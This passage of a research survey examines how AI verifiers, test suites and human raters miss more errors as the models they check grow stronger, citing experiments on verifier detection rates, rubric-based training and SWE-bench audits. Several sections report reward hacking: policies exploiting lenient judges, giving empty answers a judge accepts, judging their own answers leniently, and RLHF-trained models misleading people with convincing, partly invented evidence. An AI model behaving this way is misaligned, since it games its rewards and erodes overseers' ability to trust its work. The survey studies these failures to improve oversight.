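Other context can make models stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers were more likely to reject a piece of work when they saw records of the procedure behind it. They caught 99% to 100% of planted errors with or without a long record, but they were always given the evidence against each faulty piece of work. The experiment therefore can't show whether such records would affect the detection of subtle errors.

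### Testing checkers under the conditions of use

A person tested on a set where half the answers are wrong may be stricter in the test than in use. Suppose a reviewer has the error rates that Evans and colleagues found, and the policy gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong. The reviewer would accept 12 of the wrong answers at the laboratory rates, but 30 at the clinic rates. The error rate among accepted answers would then be 0.38% instead of 0.17%. Bayes' rule can't correct for this, because the detection rate itself differs between the test and use. If the policy's errors were also subtler than those in the test, the reviewer would miss even more.

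Evans and colleagues suggest slipping known cases into routine work as a regular audit. This keeps errors rare and the reviewer unaware of the test. With AI answers, the inserted errors would also have to be as hard to spot as the policy's own errors.

The experiment that was impossible with radiologists is easy to run on AI verifiers. A team can give a verifier the same wrong answers at the start of a new conversation, after a run of correct answers, and after a batch in which half the answers were wrong, then compare the detection rates. If the rates differ, the team should test the verifier with the prompt, batch size and conversation history it will have in use.

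## Experiments that pair the same verifiers with weaker and stronger models

A strong model's errors may look harder to catch simply because it fails on different questions from a weak one. To find out whether the errors themselves are subtler, researchers have to keep the verifiers and questions fixed and change only the model that answers. The largest experiment of this kind is by Zhou and colleagues.

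### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered questions from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on academic subjects and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. Each then checked the answers of all 15 models, including its own. The verifier received the question and the answer, but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

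To compare detection rates fairly on their balanced test sets, the researchers kept only the problems on which all 15 models had given at least one wrong answer. They then picked one wrong answer per model for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Without this control, many of a weak model's errors would be on easy problems that a strong model never gets wrong.

Nearly every verifier caught a smaller share of errors as the answering models became stronger, and this happened in all three subjects. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

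The table shows what this difference would mean for a policy that gets 10% of its answers wrong, if the verifier also rejects 5% of correct answers.

| For 10,000 answers | Detection rate 68% | Detection rate 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 680 | 170 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 320 | 830 |
| Correct answers rejected | 450 | 450 |
| Residual error rate | 3.6% | 8.8% |

At the lower detection rate, the verifier cuts the error rate only from 10% to 8.8%, and it rejects more than two correct answers for every wrong one.

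A falling detection rate also means that accepted answers improve much less than the policy does. Suppose the policy's error rate falls from 30% to 10% while the detection rate falls from 68% to 17%. The error rate among accepted answers then falls only from 12.6% to 8.8%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the verifier. Gemma2-27B's share of correct answers was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's before checking, but only 2.5 points higher among the answers GPT-4o accepted.

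Verifiers accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers from stronger models, but this did little to offset the fall in error detection. That share was mostly above 70% even for weak models and approached 100% for the strongest.

The finding that stronger models make fewer surface errors is based on 98,782 wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini checked them for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers.

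In one of the researchers' examples, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the problem is to find the probability that their sum is even, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B's solution stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both people choose 2, but was otherwise consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's.

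Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on the detection rate of most verifiers. But two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easier problems, so difficulty may matter more for the reasoning models that developers now commonly use. These two models still caught fewer errors from stronger policies, and so did the much larger Qwen3-235B. The trend also held with two other prompts, one telling the verifier to solve the problem first.

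### Could something else explain the fall?

Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of it, since a verifier that accepts a correct answer that the key marks wrong appears to have missed an error. The control makes this more likely, because even the strongest model appears to fail a problem whose key is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two AI models to recognise correct answers in unusual formats, but that doesn't help when the key is wrong.

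Errors in the answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole drop in detection, though. If Qwen2.5-72B really caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's errors and rejected 5% of its correct answers, about four in five of the answers marked wrong would have to be right for the measured detection rate to be 17%.

Model family could also have widened the gap, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are both Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B isn't. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured a related effect using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, which came from all six and weren't labeled by author. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself.

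Qwen2.5-72B's odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 10 times higher when the answer came from Qwen3-32B than when it came from Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that difference could arise because the two Qwen models may share blind spots, though probably fewer than a model shares with itself. The general trend must have another cause, because verifiers from other families also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors.

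*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models become stronger, they get worse at checking their own answers but better at checking answers from other model families. A team whose policy has improved might therefore gain more from using another developer's model as the verifier than from using a newer version of the policy itself.

A team using Qwen3-32B could also see a detection rate higher or lower than 17%, because the experiment counted every problem equally, however often the model failed it. If a model fails one problem once in 64 attempts and another 60 times, the experiment gives both the same weight, but in ordinary use nearly all the wrong answers would be to the second. Equal weights make the comparison between models fairer.

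### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader judge its answer. They took 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and collected answers from seven models. Three small AI models judged each answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

The table shows results for wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, split by whether raters caught the error without the explanation.

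| Model | Accuracy | Errors first missed: share caught with the explanation | Errors first caught: share still caught with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 48% | 84% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 33% | 66% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 7% | 20% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% |

DeepSeek-V3's explanations did more harm than good here. When raters saw them, they caught only 5% of the errors they had missed before and missed 72% of the errors they had caught. Some of those new misses may come from the procedure, because raters could reason before judging an answer alone but had to judge one with an explanation immediately. But the procedure was the same for all seven models, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3's errors were so much harder to catch than OLMo2-7B's.

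Higher accuracy didn't always make errors harder to judge. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick got 90% right, yet its explanations revealed 78% of the errors that raters had first missed, the highest share for any model. The figures for the best models in mathematics are imprecise because a model with 98% accuracy makes only about four errors in 200 questions. The study also didn't restrict the comparison to questions that every model had failed, so some of the differences between models could come from the questions.

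People didn't benefit much from the explanations either. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition problems. The students were right 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% with one.

The same study followed two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to following one policy as it improves. The models' accuracy rose on all four benchmarks in this comparison. Of the errors that raters had caught without the explanation, the share they still caught with it fell from the first stage to the last in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Of the errors they had missed without the explanation, the share they caught with it rose in six combinations and fell in two.

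These changes are small compared with the differences between models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, OLMo2-7B's accuracy rose from 31% to 75%, while the share of errors that raters caught fell from 91% to 82%. Some figures also vary between the study's analyses. For the finished Tulu model on GSM8K, the share of missed errors that the explanation revealed was 66% in one analysis and 51% in another.

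Raters caught a smaller share of errors in all eight combinations after the models went through preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce answers that judges prefer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes explanations more fluent and removes clues to errors. But rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style didn't consistently help the raters. In mathematics, raters did better when a model compared each answer with several alternatives and pointed out doubtful steps. This adds information missing from the original explanation, so making a polished explanation plainer may not be enough to reveal its errors.

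### Why scores fell from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Benchmarks built from stronger models' answers also tend to produce lower scores. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks verifiers to find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit and colleagues) sets the same task using solutions from leading models of 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to rate reasoning steps, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Each score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's success rates on flawed and correct solutions.

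*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. Its scores use a different formula, so the 68.2 in the table isn't directly comparable with the other two.

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of solutions | 12 open Qwen and Llama models | Correct solutions altered by GPT-4o | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
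| Errors | Natural | Injected | Natural |
| Difficulty of problems | School to olympiad | Mostly below olympiad | Recent olympiads |
| Open-ended problems, such as proofs | 10% | None | 78.5% |
| Score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |

The score of 37.3 on Hard2Verify is low partly because the verifier found the exact step of the first error in only 28% of flawed solutions. It still rejected 78% of them, so a team that only needs a verdict on the whole solution would face a false-acceptance rate of 22%. The verifier also rejected 44% of the correct solutions, which lowered its score further.

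General-purpose models more often erred by accepting faulty steps. When they had to judge every step, GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the faulty steps and 98% of the correct ones, and Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90% of the faulty steps and 98% of the correct ones.

GPT-5 did much better, rejecting 94% of the flawed solutions and accepting 86% of the correct ones. Flawed solutions made up 79% of the whole set but only about 22% of those that GPT-5 accepted. The errors of leading models in 2025 were therefore hard for many verifiers to catch, but a verifier about as strong as those models could catch most of them.

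Several differences between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify could have lowered the scores, including the strength of the policies. Within Hard2Verify, the three policies received similar problems and the same grading, and verifiers caught the largest share of errors from Claude Sonnet 4, which produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. But a model's accuracy doesn't fully predict how hard its errors are to spot. GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet as verifiers, both models had the most trouble with Gemini's errors.

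Harder problems also lower verifiers' scores. In ProcessBench, largely the same models wrote the solutions at every difficulty level, and existing step-scoring verifiers did worse on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that much of this effect comes from verifiers rejecting correct answers. The Qwen verifier's 44% false-alarm rate on Hard2Verify fits that explanation.

The grading standard could also account for some of the misses. Pandit and colleagues had experts mark a step wrong if it used a theorem without properly establishing that its conditions held. The prompt they gave the verifiers described incorrect steps as wrong, inconsistent or based on an earlier error, but didn't mention insufficient justification, so a verifier could follow the prompt and still disagree with the experts. Other misses were clear mistakes by the verifier. One Gemini solution stated that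 an identity held everywhere but proved it at only one point, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Counting each kind of miss would require a second set of labels based on a looser standard.

The experts also counted every step that relied on an earlier error as wrong. That rule makes the step-by-step task harder, but it can't explain the low scores for finding the first error, because it only affects later steps.

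ProcessBench may also have made its test easier by discarding the solutions that experts couldn't agree on, which were about 30% of the total. Disagreement was most common on hard problems. The first three experts agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions from the hardest set. Hard2Verify instead resolved disagreements through further rounds of review.

ProcessBench also shows a problem with studies that judge solutions by their final answers. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step on the school problems, compared with 52% on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues would have counted all of these solutions as correct. Some of the "false alarms" on their hardest problems may therefore be cases of verifiers correctly rejecting faulty reasoning.

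### Natural and injected errors

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify both use natural errors, so injection can't explain the fall between them. Many other benchmarks rely on injected errors, which are easy to produce and have known locations. If injected errors are easier to spot than a policy's own errors, these benchmarks will underestimate the false-acceptance rate.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each model reviewed 42 designs in three versions: one correct, one with a real bug written by an AI model, and one with an injected bug. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). They rejected about 22% of the correct designs in either comparison. A benchmark with only injected bugs would have measured the false-alarm rate accurately but understated the false-acceptance rate by a factor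 of about three.

The suggested explanation is that an injected bug often changes a single visible symbol, such as a plus sign, while an AI-written bug is part of code that the model wrote to look right. Weak and strong models' errors in mathematics differ in a similar way.

The gap was larger in a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds low-confidence answers. According to *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered correct answers in the planted-error test. It was therefore only slightly better at catching real errors than withholding answers at random.

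Injected errors aren't always easy to catch. PRMBench includes nine categories, some of which test for redundant or circular reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored about 74 on false statements but only 50 on redundant steps, which don't make an answer wrong. Its overall score therefore depends partly on which categories Song and colleagues chose. Their reviewers checked a tenth of the altered solutions and found that just over 92% of the changes were valid.

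Even a varied set of planted errors may not match the errors a policy makes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 errors planted in 10 research papers and names this possible mismatch as its most important limitation. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that any measurement of false acceptance has to use the policy's own errors, because a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its policy tends to make.

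However, natural errors need reliable labels. *RTLReviewBench* used simulations to determine which designs were faulty. Before an audit of those simulations, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained model.

### Evidence from newer models

Zhou and colleagues' strongest policy is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the models in Zhu and colleagues' study also date from 2024 and 2025. Verifiers have improved too, so whether false acceptance rises in practice depends partly on whether models improve faster than verifiers.

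Some newer verifiers reject correct work more often than they accept faulty work. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* were also much more likely to reject a correct design than to accept a faulty one. In these tasks, a team would face more false alarms than the verifier's balanced accuracy might suggest.

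But neither benchmark tests the same verifiers on solutions from both weaker and stronger models. A verifier could be strict on average and still miss more errors as the models producing the solutions improve. One that detects 95% of today's invalid solutions could detect a smaller share of the next model's.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) includes newer models but can't show how a model's capability affects verifier accuracy. It examined how easily judges could recognise faulty programs that had passed their tests. The programs came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from two models by leading laboratories, neither of which was among the strongest available in July 2026. The researchers selected the small and large models' programs differently, and the programs were judged at different stages of the experiment. The paper therefore warns against attributing the difference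 in results to the models' capability, and against assuming that stronger models' errors would be either harder or easier to recognise.

No published study appears to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' full comparison with the leading models of late 2026. Their finding is good evidence that a verifier's detection rate can fall sharply when a stronger model writes the answers, but the drop from 68% to 17% isn't a reliable forecast for a current policy and verifier.

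## What happens to a verifier's errors during training

Following a single policy through training shows what happens to a verifier's errors as a model improves more directly than comparing different models does. It also captures the effect of the policy learning from the verifier's verdicts, including the wrong ones, which those comparisons leave out.

### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

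In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier credited. A false acceptance here means that the verifier credited a criterion the answer didn't meet.

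The researchers chose two verifiers by testing candidates on the starting model's answers. The reference standard was a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they compared the verifier with the panel on the same 300 test questions per subject. Among the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check, they counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

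| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each of these four combinations only once, but they repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

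### What the rising share measures

The published figure, the share of new credits that are wrong, is closer to a residual error rate because it is a share of what the verifier accepted. It is not a false-acceptance rate, which would be the share of unmet criteria that the verifier credits.

The share of credits that are wrong can rise even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose that between two checks the verifier grants 39 wrong credits and 61 right ones, so 39% are wrong. If the policy later stops improving and earns only 21 right credits between checks, 39 wrong credits would make up 65% of the total.

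Genuine gains stopped under the weak verifier. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then slipped to 0.353. Some of the rise in the wrong share would therefore have happened even if the verifier had given wrong credits at a constant rate.

Mahmoud and colleagues counted 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, about seven times as many from the weak verifier as from the strong one, or roughly 46,800 against 6,700. If about 60% of the weak verifier's new credits and 20% of the strong one's were wrong, the two granted similar numbers of right credits, about 31,000 and 27,000, and the weak verifier's extra credits were mostly wrong. These totals don't show when the wrong credits were granted, so they can't show how much of the 26-point rise in medicine came from more wrong credits and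 how much from fewer right ones.

The false-acceptance rate probably rose anyway, because it depends on how many wrong credits there are at a given time, not on how fast new ones appear. The test questions and criteria stayed the same. After step 250, the panel found that the medical answers met slightly fewer criteria, yet the weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end of training. The verifier must have credited more criteria that the panel rejected or disagreed about, or wrongly rejected fewer. Wrongful rejections made up only 7% of its medical verdicts before training, which limits how much of the rise a drop in them could explain.

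The paper doesn't report false-acceptance rates for each checkpoint, so the size of the increase is unknown. The "false-positive rate" it lists for the weak verifier at the start of training, 10.3% in medicine, is a share of all verdicts, since it adds up to 100% with the false negatives and the agreement. The starting model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so the weak verifier was wrongly crediting roughly 14% of the unmet ones. In science, it was wrongly crediting roughly 28% of them.

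Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with their own rubrics, support the view that the weak verifier's later rewards were misleading. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The gap between the two verifiers may be smaller than the panel's judgments suggest. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the strong verifier and the panel's members all scored around 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the weak verifier scored only four to six points lower. Part of the strong verifier's advantage could come from judging the way the panel does, including making the same mistakes.

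The weak verifier's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that weren't in the answer, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The proportions hardly changed during training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the selection formula, which predicts a shift towards the errors that the verifier accepts most often. The groups are broad and include only errors that the verifier accepted, so they can't show how the policy's other failures changed.

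Even the strong verifier didn't ensure better answers. Judges preferred the trained medical policy to the starting model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. A verifier could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward worse answers.

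### How false acceptances affect learning

A policy learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. If the verifier's false-acceptance rate is *a* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, a correct answer earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference, 1 − *a* − *f*, is Youden's J.

In the earlier example with three kinds of error, the false-acceptance rate rose from 17.5% for the weak policy to 64% for the strong one. With false alarms at 5%, that lowers J from 0.78 to 0.31, so the verifier's signal is only about 40% as strong. Zhou and colleagues measured a fall in detection from 68% to 17%, which would lower J from 0.63 to 0.12 at the same false-alarm rate.

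According to Gupta and Joshi, theory predicts that if errors are random, a policy learns more slowly as J falls, stops learning when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments mostly agree. In one they describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on competition problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

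Some training methods correct the reward for the verifier's known error rates, and an outdated rate makes the correction wrong. A simple correction subtracts the false positive rate, a, from each reward and divides the result by J, the true positive rate minus a, so that wrong answers receive 0 on average and correct ones receive 1. If a team used the weak policy's false positive rate of 17.5% after the actual rate had reached 64%, wrong answers would receive an average of 0.60.

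Systematic errors can do more damage than one would expect from J. A wrong answer that the verifier consistently accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so the policy can learn to produce such answers. If it does, the false-acceptance rate rises, and the J measured before training no longer describes the verifier.

If a verifier accepts nearly everything, learning stops. GRPO compares the answers to each question with one another, so it gets no training signal when they all receive the same reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model trained to explain decisions. An exact verifier measured the true score of every answer, even when a deliberately degraded verifier supplied the reward. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. A degraded verifier that checked only the final decision was accepting every answer almost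 as soon as training began, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps and ended with a true score of 0.71.

Another degraded verifier in the same experiment gave rewards well below the true scores, yet the model still reached 0.84 and 0.88 in two runs. The paper concludes that policies exploit a verifier's leniency towards behaviour they can produce.

### Runs that tracked false acceptances

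In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. At every training step, they measured the false-acceptance rate by generating 256 answers and comparing the faulty checker's verdicts with the true ones.

When the added errors were random, the false-acceptance rate stayed constant and the models mostly just learned more slowly. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and the models stopped improving before they had learned to calculate exactly.

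The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how well the models turned out. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 86% with a correct checker, stalled at 64% when the checker accepted one word, and fell to 0.6% when it accepted another. The first word tended to appear with ordinary reasoning, the second with a habit that produced wrong answers. If a phrase was rare at the start and appeared mostly in poor answers, training made it rarer, so the policy never exploited the checker's acceptance of it.

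Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct checker once every 10 steps. This largely restored learning in the runs that had stalled, but the faulty checker's false-acceptance rate usually still rose to 100%. The models learned to calculate correctly while also doing whatever the faulty checker rewarded, so a policy can become accurate even as one of its verifiers comes to accept every wrong answer.

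Verifier errors that arise naturally don't always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment with 250 programming tasks, each of which originally had about three tests. Some wrong programs passed these tests every time. The researcher trained one group of small models with the original tests and another with about 100 extra tests per task, keeping everything else the same.

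The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups of models finished within 0.2 points of each other. Wrongly rewarded programs were no more common after 400 or 800 steps than at the start. The models were already writing the same wrong programs before training, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests. An audit of 2,821 apparent false acceptances found that only 48% were certainly wrong programs, so treating the extra tests as always right would have overstated the problem.

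The false-acceptance rate can rise even when the number of false acceptances stays constant. Suppose 10% of all programs are wrong but rewarded throughout training. If the share of programs that are wrong falls from 50% to 40%, the false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 25%. The result is still reassuring about these tests, but all the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model might find gaps in the tests that these couldn't.

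AI judges have failed more dramatically. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Training the judge to reject the known exploits cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42, but a new search found other exploits. In another study, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

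In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi note that no one has directly measured the growth of exploitable false acceptances in reinforcement learning. The experiments above come close. Egashira and colleagues measured this growth, but only for errors they had added themselves. The programming experiment used a real test suite, but its false acceptances didn't grow. Mahmoud and colleagues used ordinary AI verifiers, but reported only the share of new credits that were wrong. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

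### Training on human approval

People's false-acceptance rates can also rise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. The tasks were questions about long texts and programming problems. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

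| Task | Source of training reward | False-acceptance rate before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about texts | Model of people's verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Questions about texts | Model of people's general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | Two simplest tests, similar to those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

These figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. The models' accuracy barely improved, so errors had become harder to spot without becoming much rarer. People didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

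After training, wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests people wrote for them. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory and included more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved and people's false-acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the earlier rise. In the question-answering task, though, the reward for correct answers didn't depend on the explanation, so people often found the arguments unconvincing and said they weren't sure. A model that learned to give both correct answers and good explanations might be harder to check than this comparison suggests.

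Later work suggests the same pattern but measures different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. It doesn't report how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which researchers trained policies against AI judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were harder to exploit than those that didn't, but policies trained against them learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as a reference. If something similar happened to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, their count of wrongly credited answers would be too low.

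### Verifiers that learn alongside the policy

Retraining the verifier as the policy changes can make false acceptances either rarer or more common. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that acted as its own verifier, so it could earn more reward either by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently. By step 400, its accuracy at following instructions had dropped from 73.9% to 55.1%, even though its measured reward had improved.

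*CoVerRL* (2026) reports a better result from training a policy and verifier together without an answer key. The verifier was poor at first but improved, and more than 90% of rewards were correct throughout one model's training. That figure doesn't show the false-acceptance rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar method that treats the policy's most common answer as correct. At the start of training, only 37% of those answers were right, but 92% of rewards were correct because most wrong answers differed from the most common one and so went unrewarded. The wrong answers that did earn a reward were the ones the policy gave most consistently.

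DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, retrained its verifier on new proofs as its policy improved. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list each proof's problems and predict its score. A verifier could get the score right while inventing the problems, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real. After they added this model's verdict to the verifier's reward, the second model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, but the verifier's scores were no more accurate than before.

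Newer models still invent problems. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of them for reasons that matched the experts'. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, therefore, its reasons didn't match.

As DeepSeek's policy improved, its errors became subtler and labelling its proofs took people longer. The company automated the work in three steps:

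1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, several further checks vote on whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses survive, the proof gets that low score. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof counts as correct. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process supplied all the new labels. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures. They also don't report how the verifier's false-acceptance rate changed from round to round.

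Repeated checks help with errors that the verifier sometimes catches, but not with errors it never catches. Suppose 100 proofs are flawed, and each check has a 20% chance of finding the error in each of 90 proofs and no chance in the other 10. Sixteen independent checks would all miss the error in only two or three of the 90, but in all of the other 10. The process would label about 12 flawed proofs as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept them. The policy and the verifier may also share blind spots, because DeepSeek started each new policy from the latest verifier.

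The best evidence that the verifier worked comes from competitions. The final system chose its highest-scoring proofs for 24 problems from three contests, and mathematicians graded them. They judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 verifier checks, and when a proof was incomplete, the system had usually identified the real gap itself. But these were the best proofs from a long search, so they don't show how often the verifier accepted flawed ones during training.

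## Audits of software tests and citation checkers in use

Experiments usually use problems that researchers chose, and often errors they planted. Audits start with work that AI agents produced for real tasks, so they can find mistakes nobody thought to plant and faults in how the checks are run.

### How a test suite checks a patch

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, collects bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, along with the tests that developers wrote when they addressed each one. The agent, which is the policy here, sees the report and the code but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The test suite serves as the verifier. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and doesn't break any that already passed.

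Developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, so they rarely anticipated other people's mistakes. In one task, an agent has to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text, but the tests try only text passwords. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-ABS* that 25 patches passed these tests but fail when the password is a number.

### Passing patches that were wrong

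Two audits used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers had screened for unfair tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that each project's developers changed for their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 68 patches broke something. They then had an AI model try to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix gave different results, and it succeeded for 260 patches.

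A difference isn't necessarily an error, because bug reports often leave some behaviour unspecified. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. They estimate from this that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

Yu and colleagues examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code around each fix, then wrote subtly faulty versions of the developers' fix and added tests to catch any that still passed.

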